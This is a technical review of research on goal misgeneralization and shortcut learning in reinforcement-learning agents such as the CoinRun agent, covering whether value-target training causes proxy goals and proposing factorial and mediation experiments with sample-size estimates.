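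In one version of the training method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose, the agent trains only on a store of 4,096 levels, favouring those where it seems to fall furthest short of the best possible return. This gives it more opportunity to memorize than ordinary training does, because it can meet a stored level many times, whereas their ordinary agents got new levels in every round. Yet when 1 per cent of the available mazes had the cheese away from the corner, the replaying agents learned to pursue the cheese and the ordinary agents still went to the corner. Repetition did not stop the agents from learning the right goal, provided the repeated levels distinguished it from the proxy. When no such levels were available, the method worked only in a version that could create them by moving the cheese.

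Memorization could still let a network keep using a proxy despite counterexamples in its training data. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies this in image-like classification problems, where a network might tell cows from camels by whether the background is grass or sand. In the paper's example, an easily learned background feature agrees with the correct answer in 90 per cent of the training data. The network first learns to use the background. Its errors on the other 10 per cent then force it to learn about the animal, unless each image also contains random details that distinguish it from the others. The network can then use those details to memorize the exceptions and keep using the background for everything else. The paper proves that, with enough such details, a linear classifier's predictions on new examples come to follow the background almost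 always.

This is the clearest account of how memorization and a shortcut can work together, but it applies only when training includes exceptions to the shortcut that can be memorized. Ordinary CoinRun training has none, so the account doesn't apply there. Placing coins randomly in 2,000 levels created exceptions, and the agent could in principle have memorized where those coins were and run to the right everywhere else, but it mostly learned to pursue coins. In ordinary training on the corner maze, proxy goals persisted despite more exceptions, but those agents had no fixed set of levels to memorize.

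A game also differs from classification, because memorizing an exceptional level means learning a whole route through it. The CoinRun agent had about 2,000 steps of play per level on average (calculated from its settings), which may have been too few to learn one. In a game with fewer levels or longer training, memorization might raise the number of counterexamples needed to correct the goal, but the CoinRun results don't measure this.

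They also don't show whether the correction worked through the actor or the critic. Randomly placed coins give the policy new evidence, but they also cause large errors in a critic that relies on the wall. When an agent misses the coin and reaches the end, such a critic predicts nearly 10 and the agent receives nothing, a squared error of almost 100. Even if this happened in only 2 per cent of episodes, it would add about 2 to the average squared error at the end of the level, far more than the errors from differences in level length calculated earlier. The value loss would then push the shared encoder towards representing the coin. Langosco and colleagues did not train a version with separate encoders, so we can't tell from their experiment how much this helped.

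## Explanations that do not need the value target

The simpler account of goal misgeneralization is that the CoinRun agent runs right because running right is easier to learn than finding the coin. Much of the research on which features networks learn when several are equally useful is about image classifiers, which have no rewards, critic or value targets.

### Predictive features and available features

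The usual reference for shortcut learning is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020). *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of networks that classify photographs by texture, where people would use shape. Such a network might misclassify a hairless cat because the cat's wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's.

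They distinguish two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they built artificial datasets from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. The predictivity of each is the probability that its sign matches the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The network sees neither number directly, only a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

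$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut stand out more in the input without changing how well it predicts the label.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input, they relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even though its predictivity was only 0.85. This bias was larger in deeper networks. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, a standard image network also relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive.

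Hermann and colleagues also derive the direction of the bias for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the availabilities of two features, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ increase with their predictivities, the direction is the sign of

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1-a_2)$$

A positive value of the expression means a bias towards the more available feature. The expression is positive whenever the two features are equally predictive but differ in availability. A linear network has no such bias. The result relies on several approximations, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size in practice.

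In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the proxy are equally predictive, so on this account their availability determines which one the agent pursues. The size of the end wall and the simplicity of "go right" would both favour the proxy. However, nobody has measured how available the coin and the wall are to a CoinRun agent, so this comparison is based on how the game looks.

### Does the bias survive squared-error training?

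Classifiers usually train on a different loss from critics. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse the squared-error loss, which is also what a critic minimizes. Like Lyle and colleagues, they use a kernel to describe how updates spread between examples. If the kernel stays fixed during training, the error along each of its eigenvectors $v_i$ shrinks at its own rate:

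$$\langle v_i,\,y-f_t\rangle=e^{-\eta\kappa_i t}\,\langle v_i,\,y\rangle$$

Here $y$ is the list of correct answers, $f_t$ the network's predictions at time $t$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\kappa_i$ the eigenvalue. In Lyle and colleagues' analysis of TD learning, the rates depended on how states follow one another and on the type of target. Because these rates depend on the network and the data, the network learns some features first even when every target is exact.

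Lim and colleagues model the training data as clusters, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut gives the right answer. A linear network learns the features of the large clusters faster. It also continues to rely on them more after training has finished. If the clusters' centres lie in perpendicular directions, the weight on cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k m_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k m_k^2}$$

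where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose $m_k$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1. A cluster with 47.5 per cent of the data then has a weight of 0.32, and one with 2.5 per cent has a weight of 0.024, about 13 times less. If the variance falls to 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96. (These figures are calculations from the formula.) So when examples within a cluster vary a lot, a network trained on exact targets can still give the rare cases too little weight.

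The formula describes training with a few counterexamples, so it is more relevant to the corner maze, where proxy goals persisted despite counterexamples, than to ordinary CoinRun training, which has none. It is also a result about linear networks, and the experiments on larger networks are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the "shortcut labels" by hand after looking at the network's predictions on test images.

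According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a feature can be a shortcut only relative to another feature. The paper proposes identifying shortcuts by how a model behaves on examples where the two features conflict. In CoinRun, these examples are the levels where the coin has been moved.

The bias could also come from a goal's simplicity, not only from how fast it is learned. A blog post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that a simple goal takes fewer parameters to specify and leaves more of them free. Many more settings of the network would then produce "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so training would be more likely to find a setting that produces the simpler goal. The post offers this as a guess and reports no experiments. A reader replied that the order in which a network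 learns things might matter more, which is closer to the explanation based on availability.

### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents generally went for the gem. A natural conclusion is that they had learned the goal's colour and ignored its shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They first found that the original comparison was flawed, because shrinking the screen image for the network made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with new objects in pure colours. This also cut a training run from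 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes.

Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in 80 per cent of levels.

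Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green instead, many agents preferred it to the gem, while others still chose the gem. An agent that had learned only "yellow" should have chosen the gem in both tests.

The agent's apparent preference for yellow comes from how the network receives an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and low in blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green grid, and training favors neither. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can see a yellow gem but not a red line. It chooses the gem because it has learned to detect green.

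To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. An agent's preference in this test explained 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Colour channels therefore account for much of the original result, but not all. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so the line's shape may also have affected its choices.

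In a further experiment, 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. Only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

This is *underspecification*, in which the training data and procedure allow several solutions and an incidental detail such as the random seed determines which one the agent learns. In CoinRun, however, Langosco and colleagues got the same proxy goal with different seeds. Availability could explain the difference. The red and green grids show a yellow line equally clearly, so which one the agent relies on can depend on chance, whereas running right is much easier to learn than finding a coin. The maze backgrounds also fit this explanation, since the original textures were not evenly spread over the three colours, and the results for red and green lines became more alike once the researchers removed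 the textures.

All these agents trained with PPO, so they had critics, and the value loss could have helped determine which colour channel an agent used. But every agent had the same kind of value target, so that can't explain why their preferences differed.

### A proxy can be nearly optimal whatever the critic encodes

An agent might learn a proxy first because its features are easy to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study why training might not correct the proxy later, and prove two theorems about which policies count as good enough.

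The earlier arithmetic comes from the first theorem, which shows that training may stop at a perfect proxy-seeker if the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The theorem also shows that such a policy's average loss after deployment can exceed $\beta C$ if the share of distinguishing levels rises to $\beta$ and, in each of them, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly falls short of the best true return by more than $C$.

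For example, with $\alpha=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, $C=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the proxy policy falls at most 0.01 short in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.5 short afterwards. The theorem compares the returns of policies and does not involve a critic or an encoder, so an agent with a perfect critic could still end training with this policy. However, the value loss might contribute to the inductive bias that determines whether the agent does.

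The second theorem concerns a different training objective, based on *regret*. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

*Minimax regret* training assumes an adversary that chooses the mix of levels where the policy's regret is greatest. Training minimizes this worst-case regret instead of averaging over a fixed set of levels. In the theorem's basic setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret on any mix. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix, and therefore on any mix it meets after deployment.

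In the numerical example, the adversary would choose only levels where the proxy policy does badly. The policy's shortfall in training would rise from 0.01 to more than 0.5, and training could no longer stop at that policy. This works only if the adversary can find or create such levels and the reward in them is correct.

In their three grid games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations of the adversary. One replayed stored levels, as described earlier. The other, ACCEL, also edited those levels to make similar ones. Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so some versions used the best return the agent had achieved in the level. Others calculated the true maximum.

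ACCEL with the true maximum return resisted the proxy in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Ordinary training needed about 1 in 10 in two of the games. But with an estimated maximum, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels in that game had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely got a high return by chance. This made the estimate too low, and the adversary did not select the levels that would have corrected the agent.

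All the agents were trained with PPO, using the same network design and the same method of estimating advantages. Changing only the levels changed the goal they pursued, so better levels could overcome any push towards the proxy from the value loss. The experiments don't measure that push, because changing the levels also changed what the critic learned.

### Shortcuts in systems without a critic

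A shortcut in a system without a critic would show that shortcuts can arise without value regression, though value regression could still contribute to them in other systems. Two recent papers describe possible cases of such a shortcut.

The first case is Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The enemy paddle follows the ball, so their heights nearly always match. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, who found that agents use the enemy paddle to locate the ball. When the researchers hid the enemy paddle, the agents performed worse, although the ball was still visible.

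Both deep and symbolic agents learned this shortcut. Symbolic agents choose actions using explicit rules about objects and their positions, so the shortcut does not require an encoder that turns pixels into features. The deep agent used PPO, so it had a critic. Dillies and colleagues don't say how the symbolic agents learned, so those agents may also have had a critic. In Pong, the agents learned a shortcut feature without a proxy goal. Missing the ball when the enemy disappears is a capability failure, because the agent has lost some of its skill.

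The same paper contains a clearer case, which involves no neural network, policy or value function. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit data, to work out the rules of Pong from the game's memory. The true rule is that the enemy moves towards the ball's height. The search instead produced the rule that the enemy moves at the ball's vertical speed, which is simpler and nearly always correct.

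In the second case, described in *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO has no critic. It generates several answers to the same question, eight in this study, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

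Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, which a web search helps answer, and half were mathematical. In each run, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to one half. One cue for the factual questions was a label that looked like an entry in a web index. After training, they gave the model mathematical questions with and without the label. On one set of school problems, it searched the web for 40.1 per cent of questions with the label and 0.9 per cent of those without it. Before training, the label had made almost no difference.

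Programming cues, such as a line from a Python script, had little comparable effect when the researchers added them to the mathematical questions. During training, the model had improved from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematical ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue becomes a shortcut only once the model has learned to use the tool well. When they added the programming cues to the factual questions, searches on mathematical questions rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. A cue therefore seems to work best when the model already associates it with the tool, and this existing association resembles availability.

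They also varied how often a cue appeared with factual questions. The cue here was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The table shows the extra web searches it caused on two sets of math questions.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | DeepMath, percentage points | GSM8K, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
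| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut survived with 20 per cent counterexamples and vanished with 30, whereas 2 per cent had been enough to correct most of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. The difference may be partly because a language model can ignore a useless search and still answer correctly, so the mistake does less harm. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each search or calculation that another model judged unnecessary, the shortcut nearly disappeared. They trained each version with only one random seed, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

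The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce a shortcut without any regression on value targets. However, an unnecessary search is a habit within a task that the model otherwise does properly, rather than a proxy goal like running to the end of a level. The result therefore supports the simpler account of CoinRun only by analogy.

### When the agent's own behaviour creates the correlation

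In CoinRun, the designers created a misleading correlation by putting the coin at the end of every training level. An agent can also create one, because its actions determine which situations it sees. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek called this *policy confounding* in 2024. It is particular to reinforcement learning, since a classifier's answers don't affect which images it sees next, but it doesn't require memorization.

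Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, illustrates this with a game called Key2Door. The agent moves left or right along a corridor with positions 0 to 6. It has to take a key from the left end to a door at the right end. The reward is 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 without it, minus 0.01 for every step. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key.

In training, the agent always starts at position 2. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it almost always has the key by the time it reaches position 6. It can therefore learn "at position 6, go right", regardless of whether it has the key. If we start it at position 6, it goes straight to the door without the key. This looks much like a proxy goal of reaching the door. The game has only one layout, so features that tell levels apart can't be the cause.

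To define policy confounding, let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state $s$ that the agent takes into account. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same difference appears in what the agent will observe next. The left side is the reward in states that the agent reaches by itself. On the right, "do" means that we set the represented part by hand and allow every state that matches it. In Key2Door, going right at position 6 earns the reward if the agent walked there after fetching the key, but not necessarily if we put it there.

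### How a value baseline can weaken the shortcut

A simple learning algorithm makes each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Most algorithms first subtract a baseline, the critic's estimate of the state's value, from the return to get the advantage. Suau argues that subtracting the baseline makes the agent less likely to ignore the key. The advantage here only determines the size and direction of each policy update, whereas Raileanu and Fergus trained an encoder to predict it.

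Suppose the critic's representation contains only the position. The table shows what happens at position 6 as the policy improves.

| Probability of choosing the best action | Probability of having the key at position 6 | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
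| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Without a baseline, the two numbers on the right would be 1 and 0 in every row. In the first row, the agent acts at random. With the key, going right is worth 1 and going left 0.662, an average of 0.831. Without it, the average is 0.019. The critic can't tell the two cases apart, so it predicts their overall average:

$$0.832\times0.831+0.168\times0.019\approx0.695$$

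Subtracting this from 1 and 0 gives the advantages in the table.

Training on raw returns reinforces going right whenever the agent has the key, and makes no change at all when it goes right without it, because the return is 0. With the baseline, the mistake produces a strong push in the opposite direction. The network can satisfy both pushes only by taking the key into account. In the last row, the rare mistake also has more than 150 times the weight of the common success. Suau proves the general relation:

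$$A(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from action $a$ in state $s$, and $P$ is how often this pair occurs among the pairs the critic cannot distinguish. $\tilde Q$ is the average return of the other pairs in that group. A pair's advantage shrinks as the pair becomes more common in the group.

The baseline cancels out over unlimited experience, but agents learn from limited batches, which may contain hardly any cases without the key.

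Many versions of PPO remove this benefit by *normalizing* advantages. They subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains only visits to position 6 with the key, and the agent goes right 90 per cent of the time. The advantages are 0.006 for going right and −0.044 for going left. Their standard deviation is 0.015, so normalization changes them to about 0.33 and −3 (calculated from the table). This makes the push to go right over 50 times larger, although the agent has learned nothing about the case without the key.

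Suau tested these ideas in Key2Door and two other small grid games. PPO agents that trained on advantages did well in training and in a test that forced them off their usual path. Agents that trained on raw returns or normalized advantages did badly on the test, though larger batches helped the raw-return agents in two of the three games. The results were similar with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that needs no critic when it trains on raw returns. In these games, the shortcut was strongest without a value baseline, so a critic can also protect against shortcuts.

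Suau draws no conclusions about more complex games, because these three were designed to expose policy confounding. Suau also does not claim that advantages guarantee a sound representation. Policy confounding is unlikely to be the main cause of the CoinRun result. The coin is at the end of every training level whatever the agent does, so even an agent that moved at random would see the same correlation. The agent's habits could at most strengthen the correlation, because a skilled agent almost always approaches the coin from the left.

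The theorem also assumes that the returns in the advantage come at least partly from what actually happened, rather than entirely from a learned estimate. Bootstrapping could therefore encourage shortcuts in another way. If a critic that ignores the key supplies one-step targets, a move from position 5 to position 6 gets the same advantage with or without the key, because the critic predicts the same value at position 6. The missing key affects the advantage only at the door, whereas with Monte Carlo returns it would do so earlier. This effect would not require the encoder to memorize anything. With $\lambda=0.95$, the CoinRun agent's advantages still included most of the reward that arrived within a few steps, so the effect would probably be weak close to the coin.

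## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test of the value-target claim would change how the critic trains, keep everything else the same, and measure how often agents pursue the proxy goal. Four searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no such study. The searches were not exhaustive, and none included critic-free training by name, so such a test may exist.

Suau's grid-game experiments come closest to separating the explanations, since he compared agents trained with and without a value baseline. But a baseline affects the actor through the advantage estimates, and the claim about memorization concerns the encoder. When Shah and colleagues replicated CoinRun, they changed the learning algorithm, the network and the number of levels together. The policy and value heads still shared the layers below them, so the result can't show what the value loss contributed.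 Brown and Young trained all 298 of their maze agents with PPO and the same network design, and they leave other algorithms, such as DQN, to future work.

### What each account predicts

The table compares four accounts of why the CoinRun agent runs right. The first is the value-target claim with its three premises. The second is that the value loss favours features of the end of the level without any memorization. The third is ordinary shortcut learning, and the fourth is policy confounding, which *Bad Habits* (2023) introduced. Each entry gives the expected change, relative to an ordinary PPO agent, in how often the agent pursues the proxy once the coin has moved. These predictions are inferences from the accounts, not published results.

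| Change in training | TD-driven memorization | Value regression without memorization | Ordinary shortcut learning | Policy confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block value gradients into the actor's encoder | Falls, along with memorization | Falls, with memorization unchanged | No change | No change if the baseline stays |
| Replace TD targets with Monte Carlo ones | Falls | Little change, unless early targets matter | No change | Little change, unless the advantages change too |
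| Add ordinary levels | Falls | No change | No change | No change |
| Move the coin in a few levels | Falls, but less if the network can memorize the exceptions | Falls | Falls | Falls, except for coins off the agent's usual route |
| Clone a coin-seeking expert, with the coin always at the end | Falls | Falls | No change | No change if the expert's route carries the same correlation |

Researchers have already moved the coin in a few levels, but this change does the least to distinguish the four explanations, because it should help under all of them. A better test of policy confounding would start training episodes at random points in the level and leave the coin at the end. This would weaken any correlation that comes from the agent's usual route, but not the correlation between the coin and the end of the level, which the designers built in.

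The third row already has some evidence against the first account, since agents trained on almost 100 million levels still ran to the end. This doesn't rule out memorization of single states, so an experiment should also measure update rank.

Changing only the value target takes some care because the usual PPO code derives value targets from the advantage estimates, so raising $\lambda$ changes both. The experimenter would have to compute the value targets separately and keep $\lambda=0.95$ for the advantages. Monte Carlo targets also need complete episodes, so the critic could not train on an episode's early states until the episode ended. A CoinRun episode can last 1,000 steps, according to Armstrong and colleagues, whereas the original agent collected play in segments of 256 steps. Even with exact returns, recognizing levels would still help the critic's predictions somewhat, so the first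 account implies only a partial fall.

The last row uses *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to copy an expert's actions and involves no reward or value target. If the coin is always at the end, an expert that seeks the coin acts much like one that runs to the end, so the clone can't learn from the recordings which goal the expert has. If clones run past moved coins as often as PPO agents do, the proxy goal doesn't depend on value targets. The prediction for policy confounding uses the term slightly more broadly than Suau does. Suau reserves it for agents that help create the correlation, whereas a clone only inherits the correlation from its expert.

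### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors, which shows whether the effect of one depends on the others. For CoinRun, three factors would cover most of the table. The actor's encoder could be trained with no value loss, with Monte Carlo value targets or with bootstrapped value targets. The agent could train on 200 or 100,000 levels, and the coin could be moved in none of them or in a small share. This gives 12 combinations.

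Moon and colleagues' two-critic version of DCPG provides a template for the first factor, because its advantage estimates don't use the value head on the actor's encoder. To remove the value loss's effect on the encoder, an experimenter would keep training this head but stop its gradient from reaching the encoder. Every run would then have the same number of parameters and the same source of advantages.

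The bootstrapped targets should use $\lambda=0.95$, as the original agent probably did. Adding a condition with one-step targets would test the first premise more strongly, because bootstrapping should have its largest effect there.

Moving the coin in a small share of levels makes the experiment more sensitive, because a modest effect of the value loss might not show if every run ignored the coin completely. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough to correct most of the behaviour, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the original study tried no smaller positive share. Agents presumably switch from one goal to the other somewhere below 2 per cent, and a small effect of the value loss would matter most near that point, which pilot runs would have to find.

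After training, the agent from each run would play new levels with the coin in random places. Its *misgeneralization rate* is the percentage of levels in which it misses the coin and reaches the end. The agent would then play the same levels with the coin invisible, which gives a coin-blind baseline for that run. If the rate were 40 per cent with the coin visible and 42 per cent with it invisible, seeing the coin would have made almost no difference. If the rate with the coin visible were only 10 per cent, the agent would clearly be responding to the coin.

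A baseline of this kind matters because an agent can collect many coins by accident. The choice of baseline also matters. Armstrong and colleagues note that their agent's score was quite different from the one in the original CoinRun study, which used another baseline.

Some levels may be impossible to complete, so the experiment also needs an estimate of the best achievable score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated this for their mazes by training agents only on levels that separate the two goals. Training agents with every coin in a random place would provide the estimate for CoinRun.

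The experiment should compare runs that are equally capable on their training levels. An agent that often dies before the end will have a low misgeneralization rate even if it ignores the coin. However, discarding the weaker runs after training could bias the result, because the value loss may affect which runs are weak. It would be safer to save copies of every network during training and compare the first copy from each run that completes, say, 95 per cent of its training levels. Runs that never reach that threshold should be included in a separate comparison of all runs.

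Agents that succeed equally often in training can still differ in skill on new levels, especially if one trained on 200 levels and the other on 100,000. A second test could therefore use the training levels and move only the coin. An agent that has memorized the layouts would still be able to navigate them, so running past the coin would be better evidence about its goal.

The last measurement tests whether the actor's encoder represents the coin. An experimenter can freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier on its features to detect whether a coin is in view. Some images must show a coin without the end wall, and others the wall without a coin, or the classifier could succeed by detecting the wall. The experimenter would also run the test on an untrained encoder for comparison, because even random features may reveal a bright object.

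If the classifier can find the coin in the features of agents that run past it, that would be evidence against crowding out. Failing to find it would be ambiguous, so the experiment should compare runs with and without the value loss. If crowding out is the cause, the coin should be easier to decode in the runs without it.

### Testing whether memorization is the cause

If the value loss raised the misgeneralization rate by 5 percentage points, that would show that it contributes to proxy goals, but memorization might play no part. *Mediation analysis* separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, such as memorization, from the rest.

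Let $T$ be 1 for runs in which the value loss trains the actor's encoder and 0 for runs in which it doesn't. Let $M$ be a measure of memorization and $Y$ the misgeneralization rate. The simplest model is

$$M=m_0+aT+e_M,\qquad Y=y_0+c'T+bM+e_Y$$

where $m_0$ and $y_0$ are constants and $e_M$ and $e_Y$ stand for chance variation between runs. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of $c'+ab$. The product $ab$ is the part that passes through memorization, and $c'$ is everything else.

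If the value loss raises memorization by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation adds 10 points to the misgeneralization rate, then $ab=5$ and memorization accounts for the whole effect. If the value loss leaves memorization unchanged, $a$ is zero and the 5 points must have another cause, which would support value regression without memorization as the explanation. If memorization rises but the misgeneralization rate stays the same, the first two premises could be true, but the third would be false.

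The measure $M$ could be update rank, the amount of level information in the actor's features, or the drop in score between training levels and new levels with the coin at the end. These measures can disagree. For example, PPG's actor carried more level information than PPO's but still did better on new levels. Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one supports their preferred explanation.

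Estimating $b$ is harder than estimating $a$ because the experimenter decides which runs have the value loss but not how much each run memorizes, and runs that memorize more may differ in other ways. Varying the number of ordinary levels helps because it changes memorization without altering the value loss. If going from 200 levels to 100,000 greatly reduces memorization but doesn't change the misgeneralization rate, $b$ is probably close to zero. More levels also give the policy more varied experience, so the test is imperfect.

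Timing matters too, because the first premise and the idea that early targets draw attention to the wall both concern the start of training. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another, and found that the agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents also valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. These effects of order were fairly small overall, since a model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model.

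An experimenter could test whether early targets fix the agent's goal by applying the value loss to the encoder only in the first tenth of training in some runs, and only afterwards in others. If they do, the loss should affect the goal more when applied early.

### Other things that change with the critic

Comparing an agent that has a shared encoder with one that has two separate networks would be simpler, but separating the networks has other effects that could influence the agent's goal. It adds parameters, and the actor may learn more slowly without the value loss's dense training signal. A separate critic can also change which situations the agent visits, as Garcin and colleagues found. The design with two critics keeps the number of parameters fixed, and comparing runs at equal success accounts for differences in learning speed.

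It does not hold the training data constant, because when the value loss changes the actor's features, it can also change the actor's behaviour and therefore what the actor sees next. Recording how often the agent in each run reaches the end without collecting the coin during training would show whether some runs had more chances to learn that reaching the end alone earns nothing.

Another experiment would vary how many layers the actor and critic share. William Hsu and co-workers at Kansas State University note that fully separating the two networks requires more computation, and that recent work suggests partial separation generalizes about as well. They ask whether a greater degree of separation improves generalization. If the value loss causes proxy goals through shared features, the misgeneralization rate should fall as the actor and critic share fewer layers. Sharing fewer layers also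 adds parameters, so the experiment would need to compare networks of the same size.

Training without a critic would not isolate the effect of the value loss, because it also removes the value baseline, which protected against shortcuts in Suau's games. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the misgeneralization rate unchanged even if both were real. Blocking the value loss's gradient from reaching the policy network avoids this problem because it keeps the baseline.

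Cloning has a similar problem, because it removes exploration as well as the value loss. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compares PPO with cloning in a navigation task. The clones learn from a planner's shortest paths, while PPO learns from its own experience, including its mistakes. If a clone and a PPO agent pursue different goals, the difference could come from those mistakes rather than from the critic.

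Comparing clones with other clones avoids this. One group would only copy the expert's actions. Two others would also train a value head on the same encoder to predict the expert's returns, one using Monte Carlo targets and the other bootstrapped targets. All three groups would train on the same recordings, so any difference between them would have to come from the value loss. A positive result would show that value regression can push an encoder towards a proxy. A negative result would be weaker evidence about PPO, because the targets would come from a fully trained expert and would leave out the early stage of training, when successes are rare.

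### How many runs it would take

Suppose runs trained in the same way have misgeneralization rates with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 percentage points, and the experiment should detect a difference $\delta$ of 5 points between two groups. With a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power (the probability of detecting a real difference of that size), the number of runs in each group is about

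$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.85\times 100}{25}\approx 63$$

The standard deviation of 10 points is an assumption, and $n$ depends heavily on it because $n$ grows with the square of $\sigma$. Published results don't establish the true value. Ramanauskas and Şimşek give no standard deviation for their agents, which split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. If half of them had chosen the red line in 80 per cent of levels and the other half in 20 per cent, the standard deviation would have been 30 points. Many agents showed no strong preference, so the real figure was probably lower.

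CoinRun results may vary less, since the proxy goal was consistent across seeds. Moon and colleagues reported standard deviations of up to 0.4 out of 10, or about 4 percentage points, for CoinRun scores on new levels. But those levels had the coin in its usual place, so the scores measured skill, not which goal the agents pursued.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per group to detect 5 points | Basis |
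|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 11 | Scores on ordinary CoinRun levels |
| 10 points | 63 | Assumed |
| 30 points | 566 | Even split between two strong preferences |

The small share of moved coins could push the figure towards the bottom row. Near the point where agents switch goals, some runs may produce agents that seek the coin and others agents that run past it. The value loss should also be easiest to detect there, so pilot runs would need to measure both the effect and the variation between runs.

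Testing each run on more levels would not greatly reduce the number of runs needed. With 1,000 test levels, the random choice of levels adds a standard error of at most about 1.6 points to a run's rate, which is small compared with the assumed standard deviation of 10 points between runs. Shah and colleagues used 1,000 test episodes and ten seeds. With ten runs per group and the same assumed deviation, an experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 12.5 points or more.

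A factorial design is efficient because each run provides evidence about every factor. With 16 runs in each of the 12 combinations, or 192 in total, each condition of the value loss would have 64 runs, enough to detect an average effect of 5 points. Testing whether the effect of the value loss differs by 5 points between 200 and 100,000 levels would take about four times as many runs.

Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a V100 graphics processor for each run, so 192 CoinRun runs would take about 5,800 hours. Each run in the small maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek built took 40 minutes. If runs in a corner version took equally long, 192 of them would take 128 hours, so it would make sense to start there and then check any effect in CoinRun.
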